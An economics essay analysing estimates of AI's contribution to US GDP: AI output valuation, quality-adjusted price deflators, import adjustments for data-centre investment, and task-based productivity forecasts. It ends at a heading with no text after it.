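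Models also go out of date. If each year's models lose their value evenly over the following two years, depreciation in 2025 is half the training cost from 2023 plus half the cost from 2024, or $32 billion. Subtracting this, along with depreciation on chips that last five years, brings net AI GDP down to about $87 billion, roughly a third of the published figure. Even the $87 billion depends on rapid growth in training spending. If spending stayed at $110 billion a year, model depreciation would also reach $110 billion by 2027, and training would add nothing to net AI GDP.

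### Why developers report so much less

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag. (The $20 billion the company announced was an annualised rate, not the year's sales.) Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The estimate of AI GDP is 14 times the two companies' combined revenue. Training explains part of the gap, because it counts as investment and brings in no revenue in the year it takes place. But the estimate also includes $164 billion of AI services, which is more than nine times their combined revenue.

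The assumptions about the split and the markup are not the source of the error. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Dina, and OpenAI spent about $18 billion, if its cost of revenue and its R&D payments to Microsoft were all for computing. At 75 cents of revenue per dollar of this spending, the method predicts combined sales of $19 billion, close to the actual $17.6 billion.

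The figures differ mostly because the estimate also covers other companies' computing. The two developers' $25 billion is 12 percent of the $219 billion. At the roughly 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that US industry pays, the island's power bill would cover about 17 gigawatts of continuous use for a year, while eWeek puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts. The other chips belong to or serve companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and many smaller users. Much of what these chips produce goes into search engines, advertising systems and free chatbots, which bring in no AI sales.

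Counting this computing makes the estimate more complete, but about $145 billion of the $164 billion comes from applying a markup observed mainly at OpenAI to companies with very different businesses. If those companies' inference is worth only what the computing costs, AI GDP falls to about $202 billion.

Most published criticism concerns the separate estimate that AI GDP grew about 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for price and quality. The dollar total has attracted less attention, and at least one commentator has misread it. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes the $250 billion total as spending on computing power and as AI "bought and sold in the market". Spending on computing was $219 billion, and much of the AI in the total was never for sale.

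## Adjusting AI output for falling prices and better models

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025 in current dollars and by about 2,660 percent in real terms. The real figure is higher because the deflator adjusts for the price of an answer of a given quality, which was far lower in 2025 than in 2024. The size of the price drop depends on what counts as the same quality, and published estimates range from 7 percent to more than 90 percent a year.

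### From 145 percent to 2,600 percent

For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected the prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They sorted the models into tiers by their combined score on eight tests, or benchmarks, and recorded the lowest price in each tier for a million tokens of input. In the tier that includes GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, the lowest price fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

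To turn many tiers into one price index, Korinek and McKelvey use a Fisher index. Suppose customers buy 100 easy answers at $1 and 10 hard answers at $10, for a total of $200. A year later easy answers cost $0.80 and hard ones $1, and customers buy 200 easy answers and 120 hard ones for $280. The first year's purchases would now cost $90, or 45 percent of the old price. The second year's purchases would have cost $1,400 at the old prices, so they now cost 20 percent of the old price. The two results differ because customers bought many more hard answers once these became cheap. A Fisher index takes the geometric mean:

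√(0.45 × 0.20) = 0.30

Prices fell by 70 percent. Spending rose 1.4 times, so real output rose 1.4 / 0.30, or about 4.7 times.

A *chained* index repeats this for each pair of consecutive months and multiplies the results, which keeps the purchases up to date. A new tier joins the index the month after its first model appears.

On this measure, the price per token fell about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer benchmark questions. For example, if tokens cost $35 per million, a 1,000-token answer costs 3.5 cents. A year later, tokens cost $1 per million and the answer takes 2,200 tokens, so it costs 0.22 cents. That is about a sixteenth of the old cost, a fall of 94 percent. Spending on inference grew about 2.45-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 16 times as many answers as the year before, so real output grew about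 39-fold a year.

Training has no comparable market price, so Korinek and McKelvey start with the physical amount of computing, which grew about 3.1-fold a year. They multiply this growth rate by the gain from better algorithms. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds a year, which is nearly a threefold gain. With both factors included, training output grows about 8.8-fold a year.

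Training makes up 44 percent of AI GDP and AI services 66 percent, while imported electricity and labour, which grew about 2.5 times, subtract 10 percent. A chained index with those shares comes to roughly

8.8^0.44 × 39^0.66 ÷ 2.5^0.10 ≈ 27

and 27 times as much output is growth of 2,600 percent.

The choice of index formula matters a lot when growth is this fast. Korinek and McKelvey also publish an index of AI *production*, which excludes the markup and the imports. It grew by 2,290 percent in 2024, the simple average of 3,798 percent for inference and 782 percent for training. A chained index with the same equal weights would give about 1,750 percent.

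### Why the $31 trillion means so little

Anyone can express real AI GDP in the prices of any year. The last column below rescales the published series to 2025 prices.

| AI GDP, billions of dollars | Current prices | 2023 prices | 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 0.34 |
| 2024 | 102.5 | 1,132 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 250.7 | 31,213 | 250.7 |

In 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 was $31 trillion, about the size of the US economy. In 2025 prices, AI GDP in 2023 was about $0.3 billion. Both columns show the same growth rates, because changing the base year multiplies every figure in a column by the same number. The $31 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, and nobody would have bought that much at those prices. The current-price figure is the relevant measure of AI's weight in the economy, and it is less than 1 percent of US GDP.

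Nominal and quality-adjusted real growth rates are easy to confuse. The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), also by Korinek and McKelvey, gives AI GDP as about $250 billion "growing at roughly 2,600 percent per year in quality-adjusted real terms". Applying that rate to that amount would give an AI sector of almost $7 trillion in 2026, while the nominal growth rate would give about $610 billion.

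### Whether a better score is more output

In the 1990s paper *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus tracked the price of light itself instead of the prices of candles, lamps and fuel. A thousand lumen-hours, a fixed quantity of light, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Conventional price-index methods would have overstated the rise in the price of light roughly a thousandfold over that period.

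This is a good precedent for large quality adjustments, but light can be measured in a physical unit that is the same for a candle and a bulb, while AI has only test scores. Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on their index may not be worth the same as a rise from 60 to 61. Comparing prices within a tier avoids some of this problem because the models in a tier have similar scores, but it still assumes that a cheap new model is as useful as the expensive old one it matches on the tests.

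Some new models may score well because the test questions were in their training data. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from ten main benchmarks and could check nine for this problem. Six showed patterns consistent with it, though other differences between older and newer models could also explain them. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the estimated yearly fall in price from 53 to 30 percent. A price index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, which can change even when their order does not.

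Buyers do not seem to treat equal scores as equal quality either. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score, yet Demirer and colleagues found that open models generally accounted for a minority of use on OpenRouter. Privacy worries, weaker brands or poorer customer support may explain part of this, but the rest is probably due to differences in quality that the scores leave out. These differences matter because Korinek and McKelvey's deflator follows the cheapest model in a tier, which will often be an open one.

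### Quality that some users do not need

Conversable Economist objects that quality adjustment describes what companies produce rather than what buyers value. Buyers may value extra speed and power a lot up to some point and little beyond it.

Usage data support this for some tasks. In late 2025 the best models scored above 0.7 on the index used by Demirer and colleagues, but about 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored roughly 0.6 or lower. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a leading model typically loses half its share of programming use in nine weeks as better ones appear, but none of its share of translation use.

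So programmers do want the extra quality. The average price of a token on OpenRouter stayed fairly steady during 2025 even as the price of any given level of quality fell sharply, which suggests that many buyers spent their savings on better models. But when the price falls to a sixteenth, a single deflator for all uses wrongly counts a translation that was already good enough as 16 translations.

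### Margins and models with no predecessor

Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the cost of computing, then deflate it with the prices that AI companies charge. This works if profit margins are steady. If competition instead cut what companies charge for $1 of computing from $1.50 to $1.00, prices would fall by a third without any chip producing more answers. Real inference output would then have grown 26 times rather than 39 times. If margins widened, the method would understate growth.

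Official price indexes tend to err in the other direction, understating how fast prices fall. Statisticians often use a matched-model method, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. But AI companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale; they release a better one at a similar price. Zhu found that from January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index fell by only 7 percent a year, while a hedonic index, which uses a regression to compare prices at the same capability, fell by 40 percent a year.

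Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found the same problem with computer chips in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018). Once the listed prices of existing processors stopped falling much, the official matched-model index understated how much the price of performance fell. The US consumer price index still uses matched models for software, without a hedonic adjustment.

In Korinek and McKelvey's tiers, a new model counts as soon as it becomes the cheapest at its level. But the first model in a new tier has no earlier model to replace, so the index leaves out whatever users gain from being able to do something for the first time. Similarly, Jerry Hausman calculated that the US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones. Considering this omission alone, real AI output may have grown faster than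 2,600 percent a year.

### Newer estimates of the price fall

Most later work finds slower declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes account of longer answers. For models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Across all models, the gain was a little over half as large. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold gain each year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounted for the rest.

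Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price fell 71 percent a year from 2024 to 2026, after adjusting for capability, speed and other features. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price was falling by a factor of 13 each year. Its researchers look for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, taking into account how long a model reasons.

The last column below shows how each estimate would affect real AI GDP growth in a year like 2024 or 2025, if training output still grew 8.8 times. The estimates cover different periods, so this only tests how much the deflator matters.

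| Estimate | What stays the same | Yearly fall in price | Real AI GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | Score tier, per answer | 94% | 2,600% |
| Epoch AI | Performance, per task | 92% | 2,250% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score, per benchmark run | 80–90% | 1,150–1,900% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability and features, per token | 71% | 900% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Capability, per token | 40% | 500% |
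| Zhu, matched models | The model itself, per token | 7% | 350% |

Correcting the last three rows for longer answers would lower their figures further. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had fallen, mainly because the only token counts dated from the summer of 2026.

Zhu's main estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 29 to 59 percent depending on the benchmarks and how error in the scores is treated, and it weights all models equally, regardless of use. In a sample of 56 models from 2025, weighting by use raised the yearly fall in prices from 86 percent to 95 percent, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. The true rate for 2024 and 2025 could therefore lie anywhere across most of the table's range, though the 7 percent estimate from matched models is almost certainly too low.

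For training, the newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They then related capability to *F*, the computing used in training:

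C = k ln F + b

Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in *F*, so comparing them gives *k*. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b*, the quality of the algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Using six instead of three would raise real AI GDP growth to about 3,650 percent. But *k* varied widely across the three Llama generations, and the yearly gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 50. AI GDP growth could therefore be between 1,600 and 9,500 percent, even with no change to the inference deflator.

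In the same equation, capability rises with the logarithm of computing, so an 8.8-fold increase in training output adds only 0.37 to capability, about two-thirds of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Either number could describe a year of progress in training, so measured growth depends heavily on the unit. Korinek and McKelvey's method counts the 8.8-fold increase in output.

### How much could reach GDP

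A sector's real output can grow enormously while its share of the economy barely changes, as happened with computing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology's share of US value added stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025. Prices fell almost as fast as computing power grew, so spending grew at roughly the same pace as the rest of the economy.

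AI has not followed this pattern so far. Its nominal GDP rose sixfold in two years despite falling prices, and its share of US GDP rose from about 0.15 percent to about 0.8 percent. The history of computers is still a reason to doubt that the share will keep rising at that pace.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains could have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. The estimate also depends on which year's prices one uses. At 2024 prices, the growth in AI output in 2025 was worth $2.7 trillion, or about 9 percent of US GDP. At 2025 prices, it was worth $242 billion, or 0.8 percent. A Fisher average of the two is just under 5 points, near the published 4.

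They call it an upper bound because it assumes that every improvement in AI passes in full into final goods and services, but most AI is an intermediate input. The law firm, for example, sells $1,000 of advice and pays $100 for AI. If the AI becomes 16 times better for the same money and the advice stays the same, AI output rises from $100 to $1,600 in the first year's prices. The firm's value added is its $1,000 of advice minus $1,600 of AI, so it falls from $900 to minus $600. Negative value added is absurd as a description of the firm, but the two figures still add up to the correct real GDP of $1,000.

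A better AI deflator therefore mostly shifts measured real output from the industries that buy AI to the one that sells it. It raises GDP directly only where AI is a final product, such as a household subscription, an export or software that counts as investment. If AI improves the law firm's advice, GDP should rise by the value of the improvement in the advice. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and do not claim that errors in measuring AI affect headline growth much today. They also accept earlier findings that the internet and other digital technology were mismeasured, but by too little to explain the productivity slowdown.

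They expect AI to be different because it may replace labour. Better chips and free websites needed people to use them, so people's time and skill limited how much these products could add to the economy. An AI system that does the whole job has no such limit. It would then make sense to compare the price of AI with human wages, not this year's AI with last year's.

That comparison and the deflator give very different results. Suppose a worker does a task for $50, and the price of having AI do it falls from $50 to $5 and then to $0.50. Under the deflator, both falls count as tenfold gains in output, but the first saves $45 per task and the second only $4.50. Large gains after that have to come from tasks that AI could not do before, and from what the replaced workers go on to produce.

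Korinek and McKelvey suggest that the price of AI would fall more slowly at that stage, or even rise, and that growth in AI capacity would feed more directly into GDP. Zhu's index stopped falling between January and July 2026, but this is weak evidence of a lasting change because the index moves in jumps when new models arrive. Two months account for half of its decline since January 2025. A shortage of chips could also keep prices up without AI replacing anyone.

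## Finding AI in official GDP growth

Official GDP has no separate line for AI, but it already includes much of the spending behind it. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which has the latest figures, reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September. Output rose about 1.06 percent in those three months, which would compound to 4.3 percent over a year. Recent estimates of AI's share of US growth range from about zero to 92 percent, mainly because they treat imports differently.

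### A $100 server in the national accounts

BEA adds up spending on the economy's output as

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where *C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. Data centres, servers and software all count as investment. BEA subtracts imports because the other terms already include them. Without the subtraction, a Japanese car sold in Ohio would count as American output.

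If a cloud company buys a $100 server made entirely abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP does not change. If an American factory instead builds the server from $70 of imported parts, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30.

An imported server can also include American work. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them. If $30 of a $100 server's price pays for American design, investment and imports both rise by $100, and the $30 should count as an export. Carpinelli and colleagues, three economists at the Bank of Italy, warn that the accounts may miss some of this income, which would make AI's contribution look too small.

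An imported server does not change GDP, because its value is added to investment or inventories and subtracted as an import. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. That conclusion leaves out the matching increase in investment or inventories.

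The parts do raise GDP in the country that makes them. If Taiwan exports the $70 of parts and used $20 of imported materials to make them, its GDP rises by $50, compared with $30 for the United States. Taiwan's economy is also far smaller, so the same sum adds much more to its growth rate. South Korea gains through memory chips, since Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026). Higher memory prices bring South Korea more income, but only a larger quantity of chips raises its real GDP. Both countries would also lose more than the United States if American companies stopped buying.

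Estimates of how much of the spending goes abroad vary. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes 75 percent overall, with close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve put the share at about half, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that servers make up two-thirds of the cost of a new AI data centre. If 90 percent of that and 10 percent of the rest goes on imports, the import share is 63 percent. Across these estimates, each $100 of spending would add between $25 and $50 to US GDP.

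### From 92 percent of growth to almost none

In September 2025, Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of that year. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth, "outpacing the US consumer as an ...". Paul Krugman thought the AI boom was driving most, and possibly all, of recent growth.

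These figures count the whole price of an imported server as part of AI's contribution, but compare it with GDP growth, which excludes imports. Carpinelli and colleagues, who collected the claims, subtracted imports of computers and parts from investment in information processing equipment and software. This reduced the contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The adjusted contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters. They estimate that technology accounted for around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give a share closer to 15 percent.

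Soto and colleagues add up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for net exports of computers and parts. The data file for *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) gives these contributions to annualised growth, in percentage points:

| Quarter | Investment | Net exports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
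| 2025 Q4 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The average total of 0.56 points is probably too high, because the method subtracts only part of the imports. Some imported computers go to households rather than data centres, so Soto and colleagues multiply trade in computers by capital goods' share of the combined trade in capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60 percent, a fully imported $100 server would appear to add $40 to GDP. The method works if businesses and households split computer imports in the same proportion as other goods, but AI servers have made the business share unusually large.

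Software matters even more, supplying 1.75 of the 2.80 points in the last column. The method counts all software, including payroll systems and video games. If half of the growth in software were unrelated to AI, the average contribution would fall to about 0.4 points. The method also counts some power facilities that serve ordinary factories and homes. However, it leaves out communications equipment, some of which connects servers inside data centres.

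Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, parts and semiconductors in the third quarter of 2026. The two are about equal, even after BEA revised the investment figure up, so the net contribution to GDP is close to zero. This estimate could be slightly too low. *Kommersant* links the rise in imports to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products due on December 4, and the comparison subtracts stockpiled chips as imports without adding them back as inventories. It also leaves out data centre construction, which is mostly domestic.

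The investment company Apollo reached a much higher figure in November 2026. Its *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes 1.3 percentage points of growth over three quarters, about 65 percent of the total, to AI investment, with software and computers contributing most. It appears to count investment without subtracting imports. The 1.3 points are also cumulative, equivalent to about 1.7 points a year, while most of the other estimates use annual rates. News reports such as EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) leave out the period, so readers could easily compare the 1.3 points with annual growth of 4.3 percent and conclude that AI's share was 30 percent.

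| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman in 2025 | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 92% of the increase in demand |
| J.P. Morgan | First half of 2025 | AI-related capital spending | Not subtracted | 1.1 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Subtracted | 0.2 to 0.6 points |
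| Soto and colleagues | 2025 Q1 to 2026 Q1 | Software, computers, data centres, power facilities | Partly subtracted | 0.1 to 1.0 points |
| Apollo | Three quarters to September 2026 | Mainly software and computers | Apparently not subtracted | 1.3 points in total, 65% of growth |
| Econbrowser | 2026 Q3 | Computers, software | Subtracted, including semiconductors | About zero |

These estimates all count every increase in computer and software spending since the previous quarter as AI's contribution, with no baseline for what companies would have spent without AI.

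AI's share of growth is less reliable than its contribution in percentage points, because the share also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. Growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was only 0.2 percent, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Soto and colleagues found a net AI contribution of 0.14 points for that quarter, or 70 percent of growth. In the third quarter, the economy grew more than 4 percent, so a contribution three times as large was only about 10 percent of growth. Without the import adjustment, AI's share in the fourth quarter would have been 375 percent.

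Revisions to GDP also change these shares. Growth in the first half of 2025 averaged 1.6 percent in the official figures that Carpinelli and colleagues used in January 2026, so J.P. Morgan's 1.1 percentage points would be about 70 percent of it. BEA has since raised the average to about 2 percent, which would lower the share to just over half if the contribution stayed the same.

### Company budgets and rising prices

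Technology companies' announcements make AI's role look even larger. Their capital spending was $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $624 billion at an annual rate, according to the Federal Reserve data. In the same quarter, US investment in computers of every kind ran at $384 billion a year and data centre construction at about $58 billion. The company totals include data centres abroad and purchases of land, which do not add to GDP because land is not produced. They also include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, also owns warehouses and delivery centres, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment, before depreciation, at the end of 2025.

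Price changes widen the gap between spending and real output. AI answers have become much cheaper, but the equipment that produces them has recently become more expensive. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. If that continued for a year, $100 billion would buy as much equipment as $88 billion had before. Unlike company budgets, real GDP is adjusted for this price increase.

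Some of the increase has reached households. Carollo and colleagues found that consumer prices for video, audio, photographic and computing products, including software, rose nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for the previous three years. More expensive storage devices and software contributed to the rise, and software companies may be passing on the cost of new AI features. The effect on overall inflation was noticeable but limited.

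Carollo and colleagues expect data centre investment to exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, more than 2 percent of GDP.

### What the servers produce later

An imported server adds nothing to GDP when a company installs it, but it can add a lot once it is running. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate how much for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for it, while running it costs about $190,000 a year. At those prices the rack pays for itself in well under a year. After allowing for idle time, discounts and other costs, they estimate that it takes roughly one year.

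If so, a fully used data centre's annual sales roughly equal the original investment. They conclude that the services could soon add about as much to GDP as spending on data centres has so far. The services' contribution could even exceed the investment's net effect, because the services are produced in the United States even when the servers come from Taiwan.

How much AI adds directly to GDP depends heavily on who buys the computing. A household's chatbot subscription, a sale to a foreign company and a training run that counts as R&D all add to GDP directly. AI document review bought by a law firm does not, because it is an intermediate input. Carpinelli and colleagues have no data on how purchases divide between final and intermediate buyers, and assume that a large share goes to final buyers because other industries have only begun to adopt AI.

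Korinek and McKelvey attribute half of AI computing to training, which supports this assumption. Export data provide less support. US exports of computer services, which include much more than AI, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That was about $8 billion, or 11 percent, more than a year earlier, an increase of less than 0.03 percent of GDP.

The rents are also list prices, and large customers pay less. At half the lowest quoted rent, the rack would take about 17 months to pay for itself. Lower rents would reduce the return on the investment and the contribution to nominal GDP, even though the rack would do the same amount of computing.

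Figures by industry offer some evidence that services are already adding to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together contributed 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 points in the second, slightly more than technology investment minus imports. Most of this came from computer systems design, which also includes much ordinary IT work.

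### What would have happened without AI

A contribution of 0.5 points does not mean that growth would have been 0.5 points lower without AI, because some of the builders, electricians and money that went into data centres would have gone into other projects. Measuring AI's effect requires estimating what the economy would have looked like without it.

Furman did this with FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He took spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction, and subtracted its 2015–2022 trend. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. In the model, it raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Over a little more than two years, that adds less than 0.15 points to growth each year, far less than the 92 percent of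 growth that Furman calculated in 2025.

Imports are the main reason the effect is small. A quarter of 1.3 percent is 0.33 percent, which almost matches the model's result. This suggests two other effects roughly cancel out. People who earn money from building data centres spend it, which raises output, while the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response, which lowers output. Furman assumes the economy was already close to full employment. The effect would be larger in a recession, when more workers are idle.

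Other investment has fallen. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, real spending on factories fell by 22 percent, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 percent each. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), lower housing investment is, for now, offsetting the upward pressure that data centres put on interest rates.

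Baker argues that data centres are taking construction workers and other resources away from other projects, but he also mentions another cause, the deportation of many workers. Many people believe that AI explains most of the recent rise in long-term interest rates, but he is unsure. The figures for other investment are therefore consistent with AI having displaced a lot of it, but they don't measure how much it displaced.

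Accounting estimates can also be too low, because none of them attributes any consumer spending to AI. Seven companies closely tied to the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched, and people whose shares go up tend to spend more. Furman includes this extra spending and estimates that the AI boom raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, twice the effect of the data centres alone. The estimate comes from a single model and leaves out any productivity gains, so it measures only the boom's effect on demand.

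### A building boom and lasting growth

Data centre construction adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing. Suppose an economy produces $1,000, including $10 of domestic work on data centres. The next year that work doubles to $20 and nothing else changes, so GDP grows 1 percent to $1,010. If the work stays at $20 the year after, growth is zero, even though the country is building as many data centres as it did the year before. If the work then falls back to $10, GDP shrinks by about 1 percent.

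Furman's projections follow the same pattern. If the extra spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, as it is on track to do by the end of 2026, the effect on the size of the economy stops at about 0.45 percent. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect reaches 0.7 percent by the end of 2028. If data centre spending returned to trend and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Goldman Sachs thinks the boost is already close to its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*).

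Data centre construction therefore cannot produce the growth rates that Amodei and Musk predict. If 75 percent of the spending goes on imports, adding 10 points to annual growth would require spending to rise by 40 percent of GDP each year. Total spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5 percent of GDP. By contrast, if AI lets the same workers produce 2 percent more, the economy stays 2 percent larger after construction stops, and growth remains higher for as long as productivity keeps improving faster than before.

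## Estimating what the users of AI gain

Any lasting gains have to come from the people and businesses that use AI, but nobody observes those gains directly. Some economists calculate them from estimates of which tasks AI can do and how much time it saves. Others look for them in productivity statistics, or ask people how much money they would want to give up AI.

### From tasks to the whole economy

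The usual shortcut from single tasks to the whole economy is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose document review takes up 5 percent of what an economy spends on production, and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. That frees 1 percent of the economy's resources to make other things, so TFP rises by about 1 percent. In general,

TFP gain ≈ share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

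Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.07 percentage points a year comes from this formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got about 0.7. Both split each half of it in two. The affected share is the share of tasks that AI could help with, times the fraction of those where using it would pay. The cost saving is the labour saved, times labour's share of the cost. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side:

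| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% |
| Fraction of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labour saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

With 57 percent in the last input, Acemoglu's product is 0.71 percent, the figure in the April 2024 draft.

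Each input differs by a factor of three or less, but together the differences multiply to a factor of ten. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and they assume that the share of tasks is close to the share of GDP. The 23 percent is an estimate for computer vision at current costs. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50 percent because they expect computing to get 22 percent cheaper each year. To estimate the labour saved, Acemoglu averages two experiments, one with customer service workers and one with professional writing. Aghion and Bunel add a third, with programmers, which found a larger gain.

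The first input matters most. Aghion and Bunel would get 0.23 points a year if they used Acemoglu's 20 percent for it and kept their own figures for everything else. Their figure for the second input looks cautious, because by most estimates the price of AI has fallen much faster than 22 percent a year. If computing costs halved every year, they estimate that the fraction would be about 80 percent, which would raise their result to 1.09 points. But cheaper computing does not reduce the cost of fitting AI into a company's work. Their results range from 0.07 points with the lowest plausible value of every input to 1.24 points with the highest.

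Newer estimates mostly fall within that range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains for 65 US industries and estimates up to 0.9 percentage points a year, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. Korinek, Jones, McCrory and two co-authors published three scenarios in 2026, which the MIT Stone Center converts to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030. Even the most extreme would only roughly double US growth. In that scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, businesses use it for 60 percent of the work in those tasks, and the cost of that work falls by 55 percent.

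*AI Economics* (2026) traces the entire gap between Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year and Acemoglu's estimate to the gain per task. Acemoglu took that figure from controlled experiments, while Anthropic used data on how people use its models. People tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it does well, so usage data probably overstate the average saving. The experiments probably understate it, since they tested tools from 2023 or earlier.

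All these figures describe a one-off rise in the level of output, spread over several years. Once every business that can profit from AI has adopted it, the extra growth stops. Baily, Byrne and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that revolutionary technologies have taken a long time to spread through the economy.

### Where the formula breaks down

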